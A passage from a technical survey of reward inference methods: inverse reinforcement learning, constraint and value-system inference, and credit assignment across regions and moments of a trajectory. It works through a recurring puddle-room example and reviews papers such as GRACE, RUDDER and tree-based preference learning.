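The first term is the causal-entropy objective, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. The algorithm evaluates both rewards under the total policy, which saves computation and makes the two value functions add up correctly. An agent with a new task then maximises that task's reward while keeping the constraint cost at each step below the highest cost in any demonstration.

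They tested this on three simulated tasks with 32 demonstrations each: carrying an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees, following a wall at a set distance, and wiping a curved surface with enough force. The demonstrations came from trained agents, so the true rewards were known. On the tray task, the method succeeded in up to 89.1 per cent of trials. With objects that had not appeared in the demonstrations, it led the next best method by up to 72 per cent. Four of the five other methods had the advantage of being given a task reward in advance. In a separate reaching task, the constraint reward had almost no correlation with the true task reward, whereas the other methods' constraints still contained parts of the task. A real robot arm also learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and then carried a T-shaped one.

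The rule can fail when a constraint works against the task. Suppose the puddle robot has weights of 1 and 2, and the task reward depends only on the number of steps. The robot usually takes route B, the longest, so the closest task policy comes from a bonus of about 2.5 per step. The remainder must then offset this bonus with a penalty of 3.5 per step. If the observer forbids bonuses, the best task weight is zero and the whole step penalty ends up in the constraint. In the tray task, by contrast, the demonstrator reached the goal while keeping the tray level, so the task features could explain much of the behaviour without distorting it.

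### Forbidden states and several kinds of expert

The constraint can also be an outright ban. No finite puddle penalty could perfectly fit the ten runs on route B, but a ban on puddles removes routes A and C from the sum over trajectories and gives B a probability of exactly 1. The ban therefore fits these runs better than any finite penalty, even if the robot only strongly dislikes puddles.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, look for prohibitions that several kinds of expert share, while giving each kind its own weights. Nobody labels the demonstrations. The algorithm, MOCI, repeats three steps:

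1. Estimate the probability that each trajectory came from each kind of expert.
2. Update each kind's weights by maximum-entropy fitting, counting every trajectory in proportion to that probability.
3. Among the states that no expert visited, forbid the one whose removal most increases the likelihood. Continue until the gain falls below a threshold.

The test used a small grid with water that no one could enter. Ten demonstrations came from an expert who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. MOCI recovered both preferences and identified the water as forbidden, but it also labeled ordinary squares forbidden when neither expert had visited them. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error in identifying forbidden states was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume all the experts have the same preferences.

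The separate weights don't seem to explain this advantage. When Shah and colleagues limited MOCI to one kind of expert, the error averaged 0.0267 over 50 sets of demonstrations, compared with 0.0233 for two kinds. The observer must also specify in advance how many kinds of expert there are.

### Human values as components

People who face the same rules may weigh the same values differently. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) treats values such as efficiency and sustainability as components and describes each person by a set of weights on them. The paper assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means, that nobody gives a value a negative weight, and that people consider other things only to break ties.

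The method learns the meanings first, from preferences between trajectories. For each value, an expert says how much better one trajectory is than another, as a number y between 0 and 1:

y = exp(R(τ)) / (exp(R(τ)) + exp(R(τ′)))

A neural network then learns a reward R that reproduces these numbers. Rankings alone would not be enough, because the weights depend on the scale of the components. In the paper's example, one route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and another scores −2.1 and −1.2. A traveller who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the routes at −5.6 and −5.4, and so takes the second. If the network had doubled the efficiency scores, it would still rank the routes correctly for efficiency. But the same weights would give totals of −9.2 and −9.6, and the traveller would appear to prefer the first.

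Once the meaning of each value has been learned, maximum-entropy IRL fits the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used simulated agents and gave the algorithm their complete policies instead of a sample of trajectories, which removed sampling error. In a firefighting simulation with 1,200 states, agents balanced professional practice against saving lives whatever the consequences. The method learned each value from 10,000 comparisons and recovered the agents' weights to within 0.002. The resulting rewards correctly ranked the trajectories in more than 99 per cent of random pairs.

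The second simulation used 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values (sustainability, comfort and efficiency). The learned rewards reproduced the agents' routes and ranked at least 95 per cent of random pairs correctly, but several sets of weights were wrong. Two of the agents illustrate why, with numbers listed in the same order as the values above.

| True weights | Recovered weights | Average component totals of the agent's routes |
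|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | −6.80, −8.99, −4.82 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | −6.80, −8.99, −4.82 |

One agent ignores sustainability and the other gives it a third of the weight, yet their routes have the same average totals to two decimal places. Fast roads also save fuel, so the two values tend to increase together. The method therefore infers a positive sustainability weight for the first agent, whose true weight is zero. The firefighting result shows that the method can recover weights when the values conflict often enough. Neither simulation used data from people.

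### Rewards written as code

Language models can write the components themselves. In Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, the reward is a short Python program, and the search for it needs no description of the task. A language model reads some demonstrations and writes a first set of programs. Each program gets a score for how well it separates demonstrated states from others:

score = average of log D over demonstrated states + average of log(1 − D) over other states

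where D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π(a | s)). The search then picks a program, favouring high scores, and gives the model its code along with some of the states it got wrong. The model writes a revision, and the search keeps the best programs and repeats. In some tests, an agent also trains on the best program, and its trajectories join the states that the next programs must tell apart from the demonstrations.

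The finished programs are easy to read. One for setting a timer on an Android phone gives a reward of 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for entering the right digits in order, and 100 for the correct time. The language model wrote these weights along with the components, so they were not fitted in the way described earlier.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of grid mazes with written instructions. With eight demonstrations per task, GRACE produced reward programs that perfectly separated new demonstrated states from other states. The researchers then trained agents on these programs, on the true rewards, and with GAIL, an imitation method that trains a neural network to tell demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour. GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per task. The table gives success rates for some of the tasks and for a single agent trained on several.

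| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors in order | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Go to a door | 74% | 99% | 37% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Sort objects by colour | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Several tasks together | 95% | 92% | 31% |

GRACE's reward programs worked better than the true reward for reaching a door because they also reward partial progress, whereas the true reward comes only at the end. The matching-door task shows that a program can separate the states perfectly and still guide an agent poorly. In other cases GRACE produced rewards that ignored the order of the doors, or that checked whether the agent had moved the objects but not where it had put them. Such errors are usually easy to fix by adding a trajectory that shows the mistake.

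These mazes barely test how well GRACE recovers trade-offs. Only the last state of each demonstration counted as a positive example, so the programs mainly had to recognise a finished task. Simulated walking robots are closer to the problems in earlier sections, and GRACE needed about 2,000 language-model calls per task for them. With GPT-4o, it beat GAIL with 200 demonstrations on three of the four robots, but scored 5,809 to GAIL's 6,521 on the humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers. Newer language models may handle such lists better.

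When agents learned slowly from a program, the researchers asked the language model to rewrite it so that the reward rose steadily along each demonstration. This helped agents open the two doors, but it also added components meant to speed up learning. A program may therefore reward getting closer to a door even if the demonstrator cared only about opening it.

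## Dividing a trajectory's value among regions of states and actions

A component can be as simple as a region. It equals 1 while the agent is in a certain set of states and actions, and 0 the rest of the time. Its component total is then the number of steps the agent spends in the region, and its weight is the reward for each of those steps. If the regions cover everything without overlapping, the value of a trajectory τ is

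value(τ) = Σₓ rₓ Nₓ(τ)

where Nₓ(τ) is the number of steps in region x and rₓ is the reward per step there.

Regions are useful when the reward isn't proportional to anything the observer measures. In the earlier driving example, no weight on speed could replace a weight on time, but an observer can approximate one by giving each band of speeds its own reward. However, the observer then has more numbers to estimate.

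The puddle room has two regions, dry floor and wet floor. With the weights fitted to the 7–2–1 runs, a dry step is worth −0.693 and a wet step is worth −0.693 − 1.320 = −2.013.

| Route | Dry steps | Wet steps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | −5.412 |
| B | 6 | 0 | −4.159 |
| C | 3 | 2 | −6.105 |

### Solving for the region rewards

Suppose the observer knows the value of each whole route but not the reward of any step. C has one more dry step than A, so a dry step is worth −6.105 + 5.412 = −0.693. Taking the two dry steps out of A leaves −4.03 for two wet steps, or −2.013 each. Real values contain noise, so no set of rewards fits all of them exactly. The observer can then use least squares, where vᵢ is the value of trajectory i and Nₓᵢ its count for region x:

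minimise over r: Σᵢ (vᵢ − Σₓ rₓNₓᵢ)²

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) study this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*. Their data are scores for whole trajectories, not preferences or demonstrations. In one of their examples, a person could score a self-driving car's whole drive but might refuse to score every action. They add a *ridge penalty*, λ Σₓ rₓ², which favours small rewards and guarantees a unique answer.

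The penalty also distorts the inferred rewards. With one trip on each route and λ = 1, the puddle room's rewards are −0.733 for dry steps and −1.745 for wet ones. With λ = 10 they are −0.773 and −0.850, which would make A look better than B. The distortion shrinks with more data. With a hundred trips on each route and λ still at 10, the rewards are −0.698 and −1.982.

More data cannot separate the rewards of two regions that the agent always visits in the same proportion. Suppose the observer divides the puddle into a left and a right half, and routes A and C both take one step in each. The data determine only the sum of the two rewards, −4.03. A small ridge penalty splits this sum equally because that minimizes the sum of the squared rewards, so the equal split is not evidence that the halves have equal rewards. If every trajectory instead took two steps in the right half for each step in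 the left, the penalty would make the right half's reward per step twice the left half's, again without evidence that the two differ.

The split matters if someone lays a board over the left half. Assuming neither half is better than dry floor, A's new value could range from −5.41, if only the right half was bad, to −2.77, if only the left half was. The equal split gives −4.09, slightly higher than B's value.

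Efroni and colleagues want an agent that acts well, and how value is split between the two halves does not affect that goal as long as every policy visits both halves equally. Their error bound is tight only for combinations of regions that past trajectories have covered well. One of their algorithms therefore gives a bonus to policies whose region counts would be most informative. They prove that the total loss compared with the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

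### Spreading each value evenly

A cruder method gives every step of a trajectory an equal share of its value, then averages the shares within each region:

rₓ = Σᵢ Nₓᵢ (vᵢ / Tᵢ) / Σᵢ Nₓᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the number of steps in trajectory i. The shares are −1.353 per step on route A, −0.693 on B and −1.221 on C. They average −0.957 over the 11 dry steps and −1.287 over the 4 wet steps. The difference between wet and dry shrinks from 1.320 to 0.330 because the dry steps on A and C are assigned part of the penalty for the puddles.

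This reverses the robot's choice. B beats A only if the penalty for a wet step is more than twice the penalty for a dry one, and here it is only 1.3 times as large. A robot that planned with these rewards would take A and rank B last.

This reversal does not occur when there are only two regions and all trajectories have the same length, but spreading each trajectory's value evenly over its steps still shrinks the estimated difference between the regions. The estimate equals the true difference multiplied by s²/(p(1 − p)), where p is the average fraction of wet steps and s² is the variance of that fraction across trajectories. For three six-step routes with 0, 2 and 4 wet steps, this factor is one third. It reaches 1 only if every trajectory stays entirely in one region.

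Even spreading is less sensitive to errors in regions with little data. Suppose the robot once takes a six-step route with five dry steps and one step on a rug, and the observer underestimates that trip's value by 2. Least squares assigns the whole error to the rug, lowering its reward by 2. Even spreading lowers it by only 1/3.

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) use a similar rule in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, for agents that receive their reward late. They give each state-action pair the average return of the trajectories that contain it, and update the averages as the agent improves. On a 50-by-50 grid, where the agent was rewarded only at the end of each episode, the resulting rewards became sensible along the diagonal route to the goal but stayed imprecise in two corners the agent didn't need to visit. Such rewards can speed up learning without being accurate,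 but an observer who wants to infer the penalty for entering a puddle needs accurate ones.

### Growing a tree of regions

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, find the regions automatically from preferences between trajectories. Their reward function is a binary tree of tests such as "is the distance to the goal at least 1.16?". Each path ends in a *leaf*, a box-shaped region with a single reward.

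The first step turns preferences into trajectory values. A label y is the judged probability that one trajectory is better than another, limited here to between 0.1 and 0.9. Bewley and Lecue use Thurstone's model, in which the difference between the two values is Φ⁻¹(y), the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction y of the area to its left. If a judge prefers B to A, A to C and B to C, each with y = 0.9, all three differences should be 1.28, which is impossible because the first two must add up to the third. Least squares gives 0.85 for B, 0 for A and −0.85 for C. These gaps are equal, though B's real lead over A is almost twice A's lead over C. Only differences between values matter, and every trajectory must connect to the others through a chain of comparisons.

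The method then spreads these values evenly over steps and regions, as above. To choose the tests, it starts with one region and tries every possible threshold on every state and action variable. It makes the split that most reduces

Σₓ Σᵢ Nₓᵢ (vᵢ/Tᵢ − rₓ)²

which measures how much the shares vary within regions. After growing up to 100 regions, it undoes the splits one at a time, merging two regions at each step. It keeps the tree with the lowest sum of the error in predicting the labels and a small charge per region.

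Each region also has a variance, the average squared difference between its reward and the shares of the steps inside it. The method treats regions as independent, so a trajectory's variance is the sum over regions of Nₓ² times the region's variance. It uses these variances to choose the next comparisons, favouring trajectories whose value plus two standard deviations is high.

These variances don't reliably indicate whether the rewards are right. In the puddle room, the wet region's standard deviation is only 0.07, because A and C have similar shares, but the true reward is 11 standard deviations from the estimate. The variance measures how much the trajectories through a region differ, but not whether the region caused their values. Shi and Knox instead keep every set of weights that agrees with the preferences. Here, if B is preferred to A and A to C, they would keep every pair of rewards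 in which the dry reward is negative and the wet reward is more than twice as negative.

In an appendix to the 2021 version of the paper, Bewley and Lecue describe alternatives they tried. Fitting the region rewards by least squares gave extreme values to regions that only very good or very bad trajectories had visited, sometimes for a single step. They also tried TrueSkill, a system for rating video-game players from team results, treating regions as players and trajectories as teams. It gave plausible rewards for a fixed tree, but rerunning it for every candidate split would have taken too long.

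### What the tree method assumes about time

Bewley and Lecue's episodes all have the same length. They assume that a region's reward doesn't change over time, and that a person judges a trajectory by adding up the rewards of its steps without discounting. Two trajectories that spend the same number of steps in each region therefore have the same value, regardless of order. They also assume that each step contributes an equal share of a trajectory's value, on the grounds that nobody knows in advance which steps were responsible. The agents later trained on these rewards used a discount factor of 0.99, though.

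Bewley and Lecue acknowledge that these assumptions rest more on mathematical convenience than on psychology. People tend to remember the end of an experience and its most intense moments, and may also judge an agent by what it nearly did or seemed about to do. To reduce such effects, Bewley and Lecue showed each pair of trajectories as looping videos side by side, with no time limit.

### Good trajectories and the wrong regions

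Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks with about 600 preferences per task, which take a person roughly an hour to give. When a program generated the preferences from the true reward, agents trained on the trees did as well as an agent trained on the true reward in two tasks and nearly as well in the other two.

They then collected preferences from 62 people. The resulting agents did well at balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, but failed at a maze and a driving task. In the maze, the tree gave a high reward to the whole upper third, although the food was only in one corner. Most recorded trajectories that reached the upper third had gone on to the food, so spreading each trajectory's value evenly could not distinguish a preference for the food from a preference for the upper third.

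In the driving task, the tree rewarded the car for facing away from a distant goal. Successful cars had often turned away to get around an obstacle, while failed ones had spent many steps pushing against an obstacle with the goal straight ahead. A test for whether the car was touching an obstacle would have explained the difference better, but the method didn't choose one.

Showing the judge new trajectories during the agent's training helped with such errors. In one maze run with program-generated preferences, the best region began at 7.95 across and 8.06 up, and the food region began at 8 across and 8 up. With a human judge (one of the authors), the maze agent stopped short of the food when the tree was frozen after 100 episodes. Spreading the same number of preferences over 300 episodes solved this problem.

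### Choosing splits by the preferences they get right

Splitting dry from wet in the puddle room reduces the variation within regions by a quarter, from 1.277 to 0.958. But the routes rank A, C, B both before and after the split. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) therefore choose the split that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences. They also replace Thurstone's model with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds of preferring a trajectory rise exponentially with its advantage in value. The earlier paper had rejected that model as too sensitive to single mistakes, but they found the change made little difference.

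Their method allows episodes of different lengths, which raises a new problem. Preferences don't determine the zero point of the trajectory values, so Bewley and colleagues set either the best or the worst trajectory to zero. They say that this doesn't affect how well the model reproduces the preferences. That is true for episodes of equal length, but not in the puddle room:

| Method | Dry | Wet | Ranking |
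|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, true values | −0.693 | −2.013 | B, A, C |
| Even spreading, true values | −0.957 | −1.287 | A, C, B |
| Even spreading, best route set to 0 | −0.163 | −0.351 | B, A, C |
| Even spreading, worst route set to 0 | 0.208 | 0.087 | B, C, A |

Setting the worst route's value to zero makes every step add reward, which favours long routes. Bewley and colleagues recognised this incentive and set the best trajectory's value to zero in the one task whose episodes could end early. Least squares avoids the problem here if the observer fits the zero point as an extra unknown.

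They tested the method on three simulated jet-handling tasks with 30 measured variables, using 1,000 preferences over 200 trajectories. A program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences. The table gives the median loss over ten runs, where 0 means doing as well as an agent with the true reward and 1 means doing as badly as random actions.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, split by wrong preferences | Tree, split by variance |
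|---|---|---|---|
| Follow another jet | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase a jet on an erratic path | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The new rule outperformed the old one on every task, but the neural network outperformed both. The trees fell furthest behind on the task whose true reward is a plain weighted sum, which their constant-reward boxes can only approximate. On two tasks, the new trees predicted the judge's preferences more accurately than the network but produced worse policies. Both kinds of model still performed well with a quarter of the data, with up to about 20 per cent of preferences wrong, and with a judge who gave less weight to early steps.

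The best tree for the chase had 17 regions and correctly penalised flying below an altitude of 50. It missed the ideal distance of 20 from the other jet, and its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. One region had a high reward even though the jet was far from its target there. That region contained only one step, which came from one of the best trajectories, and it received that trajectory's full share. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) discuss the same experiments in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* and note that replacing the program with real pilots would be costly, so how well the method captures a pilot's preferences remains unknown.

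Such errors can also arise without even spreading. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) fit all the tests and leaf rewards together, directly to the preferences. In one experiment, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart without letting the cart leave its track. The training trajectories came from random actions, so the pole usually fell long before the cart could do so. The learned tree rewarded an upright pole and largely ignored the cart's position. Agents trained on it balanced the pole for all 200 steps from the usual start, but scored only 7.7 when they started at the edge of the track, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. A neural network trained on the same preferences had the same fault, but Kalra and Brown could see it in the tree before training an agent.

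### Using demonstrations instead

All these methods need information about which trajectories are better than others, and demonstrations alone don't provide it. If the observer gave every demonstration the same value, and all had the same length, spreading each demonstration's value evenly over its steps would give every visited region the same reward.

One solution is to turn demonstrations into preferences, as Kalra and Brown note earlier researchers have done. In the puddle room, the observer can treat each run as a preference for the chosen route over each of the other two. B beats A by 7 to 2, B beats C by 7 to 1, and A beats C by 2 to 1. The Bradley-Terry model fits these results exactly, and least squares on the resulting values recovers −0.693 and −2.013. But the observer must know which routes were available, and this method counts ten runs as twenty independent preferences.

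The maximum-entropy model needs no conversion, because region counts are ordinary component totals. But the rule for splitting regions has to change, since there are no trajectory values to vary within a region. A natural rule is to choose the split that most increases the likelihood of the demonstrations. With a single region, the best fit is a bonus of 0.83 per step, because the robot usually took the longest route. That model predicts 0.77 wet steps per run, compared with 0.6 in the demonstrations. Separating wet from dry removes the mismatch and makes the ten runs 2.7 times as likely, which is only weak evidence for the split. Each candidate split also requires recomputing the model's expected counts, which is much slower than averaging shares.

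Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) developed an algorithm that builds regions from demonstrations. The user supplies many simple yes-or-no features, and the algorithm uses "and" to combine the ones that matter. Arora and Doshi explain that it repeatedly builds a small regression tree over the states until the reward is consistent with the demonstrated behaviour. According to *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the algorithm works well for discrete states but is unsuitable for continuous ones. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) needs neither ready-made features nor preferences, but it builds its reward from a few nonlinear functions of the state instead of regions.

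## Dividing a trajectory's value among its moments

An observer may want to know which moments made a trajectory good or bad. They can calculate this from the component weights. If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the four steps of route A contribute −1, −3, −3 and −1. But if the observer knows only that the whole route has a value of −8, any four numbers that add up to −8 fit equally well. Other routes help only if they share steps with A, and even then, as the earlier example of puddles penalized on exit showed, the timing of a penalty can change without changing any route's total value. A method therefore needs a rule for dividing the −8 among the steps, and different rules give very different answers.

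| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −1 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Equal shares | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Change in the predicted return | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares of a model's attention | −3.2 | −2.4 | −1.6 | −0.8 |

Crediting each step with the change in the predicted return assigns everything to the first step, because the robot never switches routes after leaving the door and the return can already be predicted from that step. The last row uses invented attention weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

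These differences matter when the room changes. If someone lays boards over both puddles, the second and third steps become ordinary dry steps worth −1 each. With the true rewards, route A then returns −4, which is better than route B's −6. If the original −8 was split equally among the steps, the two routes tie. If the whole −8 was assigned to the first step, the boards don't reduce it, and a robot that plans with these numbers keeps avoiding A.

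### Crediting changes in the predicted return

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, wanted to help agents learn when a reward arrives long after the action that earned it. Their data are episodes with known returns, not preferences or demonstrations. They train a neural network to predict an episode's return after each step, and then set

credit for step t = predicted return after step t − predicted return after step t − 1

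The prediction before the first step counts as zero. The credits add up to the final prediction, and the method adds any remaining error as an extra reward at the end. Every episode therefore keeps its original return, so the same policies remain optimal. If the predictions are exact, future credits average zero after every step, so an agent can compare actions by their immediate credit alone.

In one of their test tasks, for example, an agent moves around a 15-by-15 grid for 20 steps. If it goes up and then right, it loses 50 points at once but gains 150 at the end, for a return of 100. Any other start earns 50 at once and nothing later. The other 18 moves are random and don't affect the return. For an agent that still chooses its moves at random, going up raises the predicted return to 62.5, because there is a one in four chance that it will go right next. Going right then raises the prediction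 to 100. The two moves get credits of 62.5 and 37.5, so the agent no longer has to wait for the 150 points.

Once the agent has learned to always go right after going up, the first move gets all 100 points of credit and the second gets none, although the task hasn't changed. The credits depend on the agent's current policy as well as the task, so they don't estimate the reward at each step.

The method also depends on the network's inputs and architecture. If the robot's feet stay wet after a puddle, a network could predict the whole penalty from the last state alone and give the puddle steps no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prevent this by giving the network mainly the changes between consecutive steps as input. They also use an LSTM, a network with memory, because the predictions of a network that started afresh at every step would vary slightly at random, and each variation would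 become a false reward. They acknowledge that false rewards can still occur.

On three artificial tasks, RUDDER needed fewer episodes than any other method to reach 90 per cent of the best return, and its lead grew with the delay in reward. The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. RUDDER learned faster than PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on 32 of the games. Its final scores were higher on 29 of the 52, a split that could easily arise by chance. It did considerably better on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues picked for their long delays. In the bowling game, for example, it moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball.

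### Cutting the trajectory in two

Lin, Wu and colleagues, in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-trajectory Reward*, also start from a known return for each trajectory. Their method, Diaster, learns a function R that gives a value to any piece of a trajectory. Wherever one cuts the trajectory, the values of the two pieces should add up to the return:

R(steps 1 to c) + R(steps c + 1 to T) ≈ return, for every cut point c

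The credit for step t is R(steps 1 to t) − R(steps 1 to t − 1). This credit depends on all the earlier steps, so a second network learns the average credit for each state and action.

The conditions still don't determine the split. On route A, the observer could give the opening pieces of one, two and three steps any values, and give each closing piece whatever is left of the −8. Values of −1, −4 and −7 reproduce the true rewards, while −8 for all three reproduces RUDDER's result. In practice, using one network for all the pieces narrows the choice, because it has to assign similar values to similar pieces wherever they occur in a trajectory.

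Lin and colleagues prove that if the pieces add up correctly, the learned rewards lead to a nearly optimal policy. They tested Diaster on seven simulated robot tasks, revealing the return only at the end of each episode. It learned faster than RUDDER on all seven and beat two other methods, one of them Gangwani and colleagues' even spreading, on most. It was slightly behind both of those methods at making a humanoid stand up. On four tasks where the robot had to move forward, steps that covered more ground generally received more credit, which suggests that the split was sensible there.

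The method can also cut a trajectory in several places. With no cuts, the network only predicts the return. With a cut after every step, the method fits separate step rewards, like Efroni and colleagues' least squares. Lin and colleagues tried 0, 1, 5, 10, 100 and the maximum number of cuts on four tasks. One or five cuts worked best, and neither zero nor the maximum gave acceptable results.

### Credit that doesn't fade with distance

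More recent methods draw on what language models already know about causes. LaRe (2025) has a language model define quantities that might explain the return, then fits a reward to them. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, have a language model read a finished trajectory and name the earlier events that explain each outcome, with a weight for each. If an event carries a reward m, each cause c receives

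m × (weight of c) / (sum of the weights of all causes cited)

The method can then pass each cause's share back to that cause's own causes, down to a chosen depth. The total reward stays the same.

With ordinary discounting at 0.99 per step, an action 500 steps before a reward gets less than 1 per cent of the signal. Here the action's share depends only on the explanation. In one example from Crafter, a game about gathering materials and making tools, the agent received 4 points at the end for collecting wood, making a sword and collecting stone. One round of explanation moved the points to those three achievements. Another round gave some of the points to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which had made the later achievements possible.

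Corcoll and colleagues gave all of Crafter's tool-making rewards at the end of the episode and varied the maximum episode length. PPO scored close to random play. The new method scored only slightly higher than LaRe at 150 steps, but about twice as high at 1,000 steps. In a game of combining items by recipe, all the methods solved the two-step recipes. Only the new method succeeded on three-step recipes, and it scored nearly as well as a version that was given the true recipes.

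Both games have recipes that a language model may have already learned or could guess, so they are favourable tests. On logged video recommendations, where causes are less obvious, weighting the training examples by explanation improved one accuracy measure by at most 2 percentage points over equal weights. The prompt that scored best on that measure hardly changed the ranking of the videos. Corcoll and colleagues also redistribute a reward they already know, whereas an observer of demonstrations has to infer the reward.

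### Following a model's attention

*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) uses preferences between short trajectory segments. The usual method fits step rewards so that the preferred segment has the higher sum. Many sets of rewards can fit the same preferences, especially when there are few of them, so Hindsight PRIOR adds an assumption about which steps matter.

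It trains a transformer, a type of neural network, to predict the next state from the states and actions so far. A transformer gives each input an attention weight, which controls how much that input influences the prediction. The method averages the weights over the network's layers to get a share αₜ for each step, and sets

target reward for step t = αₜ × (sum of the currently predicted rewards in the segment)

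The reward network then minimises the usual preference error plus λ times the squared distance from these targets. Verma and Metcalf argue that people judge behaviour by the few states that best summarise it, and that these are the states that best predict what follows.

They compared it with four other preference-based methods on six robot-arm tasks and three movement tasks. On a scale where 1 matches an agent trained on the true reward, it averaged 0.66 on the arm tasks, where the other methods scored 0.53 to 0.56, and 0.59 on the movement tasks, where the others scored 0.48 to 0.55. On a window-opening task, their method did better with 20 per cent of the labels wrong than PEBBLE, the method it builds on, did with none wrong.

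The evidence that the attention weights reflect importance is mixed. The best argument that they do is that giving every step an equal share worked only about as well as PEBBLE, so the uneven shares must have contained something useful. However, exaggerating the differences between the weights did not change performance, and teaching the reward network about the environment's dynamics in another way, without any redistribution, produced part of the gain. The agent also learned nothing when the attention targets overwhelmed the preferences.

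The experiments couldn't test the claim about people, because a program supplied the preferences by adding up the true rewards. The program had no selective attention to compare with the transformer's. Verma and Metcalf looked at some of the states the transformer attended to and found them reasonable, but they acknowledge that different people may find different states important and leave the comparison with human attention to future work.

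There are also reasons to expect mismatches. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022), an earlier version of the method, relies on the observation that attention tracks how often states occur together. A corridor the robot always uses could therefore get a lot of weight even if nobody cares about it. (That version needed 40 preferences on a small grid where PEBBLE needed 96, but it also used hand-made symbols and a second model to predict the labels.) Because attention weights are never negative, all the targets in a segment also have the same sign. If a segment contains one large reward and an equally large penalty, its sum is zero, so every target is zero regardless of how much attention those two steps receive.

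Attention weights are therefore better treated as a rough guide that helps when preferences are scarce. Changing a step and seeing whether the judge's preference changes would give stronger evidence of that step's importance.

### What people judge in a segment

The preference methods described so far assume that people compare the rewards inside each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose an agent is trying to reach a goal and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, but most people would surely prefer the first.

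Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which the agent's actions fall short of the best ones available:

regret = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V\*(s) is the best return available from state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. The two steps towards the goal have no regret, while the two steps away have a total regret of 4 because the agent must also walk back. If the odds of preferring a segment rise exponentially as its regret falls, people choose the segment towards the goal 98 per cent of the time.

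If preferences are based on regret, unlimited preferences over all pairs of segments of a given length determine which policies are optimal. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal segments rank highest, and the actions in them are the optimal actions. Knowing these actions doesn't determine the size of each step's reward.

Summed reward can fail to determine even the optimal policies, in three situations:

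- **The judge never makes mistakes.** Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances, and the alternative is a safe 0. The judge ranks winning above safety and safety above losing. The ranking would be the same if the prize were 9, but the gamble would no longer be worth taking.
- **Episodes vary in length.** Adding a constant to every reward can then change the best policy, as in the puddle room, but it changes no preference between equally long segments.
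- **Segments have only one step.** The discount factor then has no effect on preferences, though it can change which policy is best.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants the rules and payoffs of a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the choices people actually made. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. When there were few preferences, rewards fitted with the regret model also produced near-optimal policies more often. With larger samples, rewards fitted with either model always produced them.

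### Mistaking value for reward

A judge who looks ahead will like a step that leads to something good, and an observer who assumes that the judge only adds up rewards will credit that step as good in itself. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a chess player who prefers segments in which the opponent loses a queen. The player only wants to win, but an agent trained on the fitted reward might pursue queens for their own sake.

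*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when people judge by regret and the observer fits summed reward, the fitted "reward" is the *advantage*, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). The advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others. In the puddle room, the first step of route A gets −2, the first step of C gets −3, and every other step gets 0.

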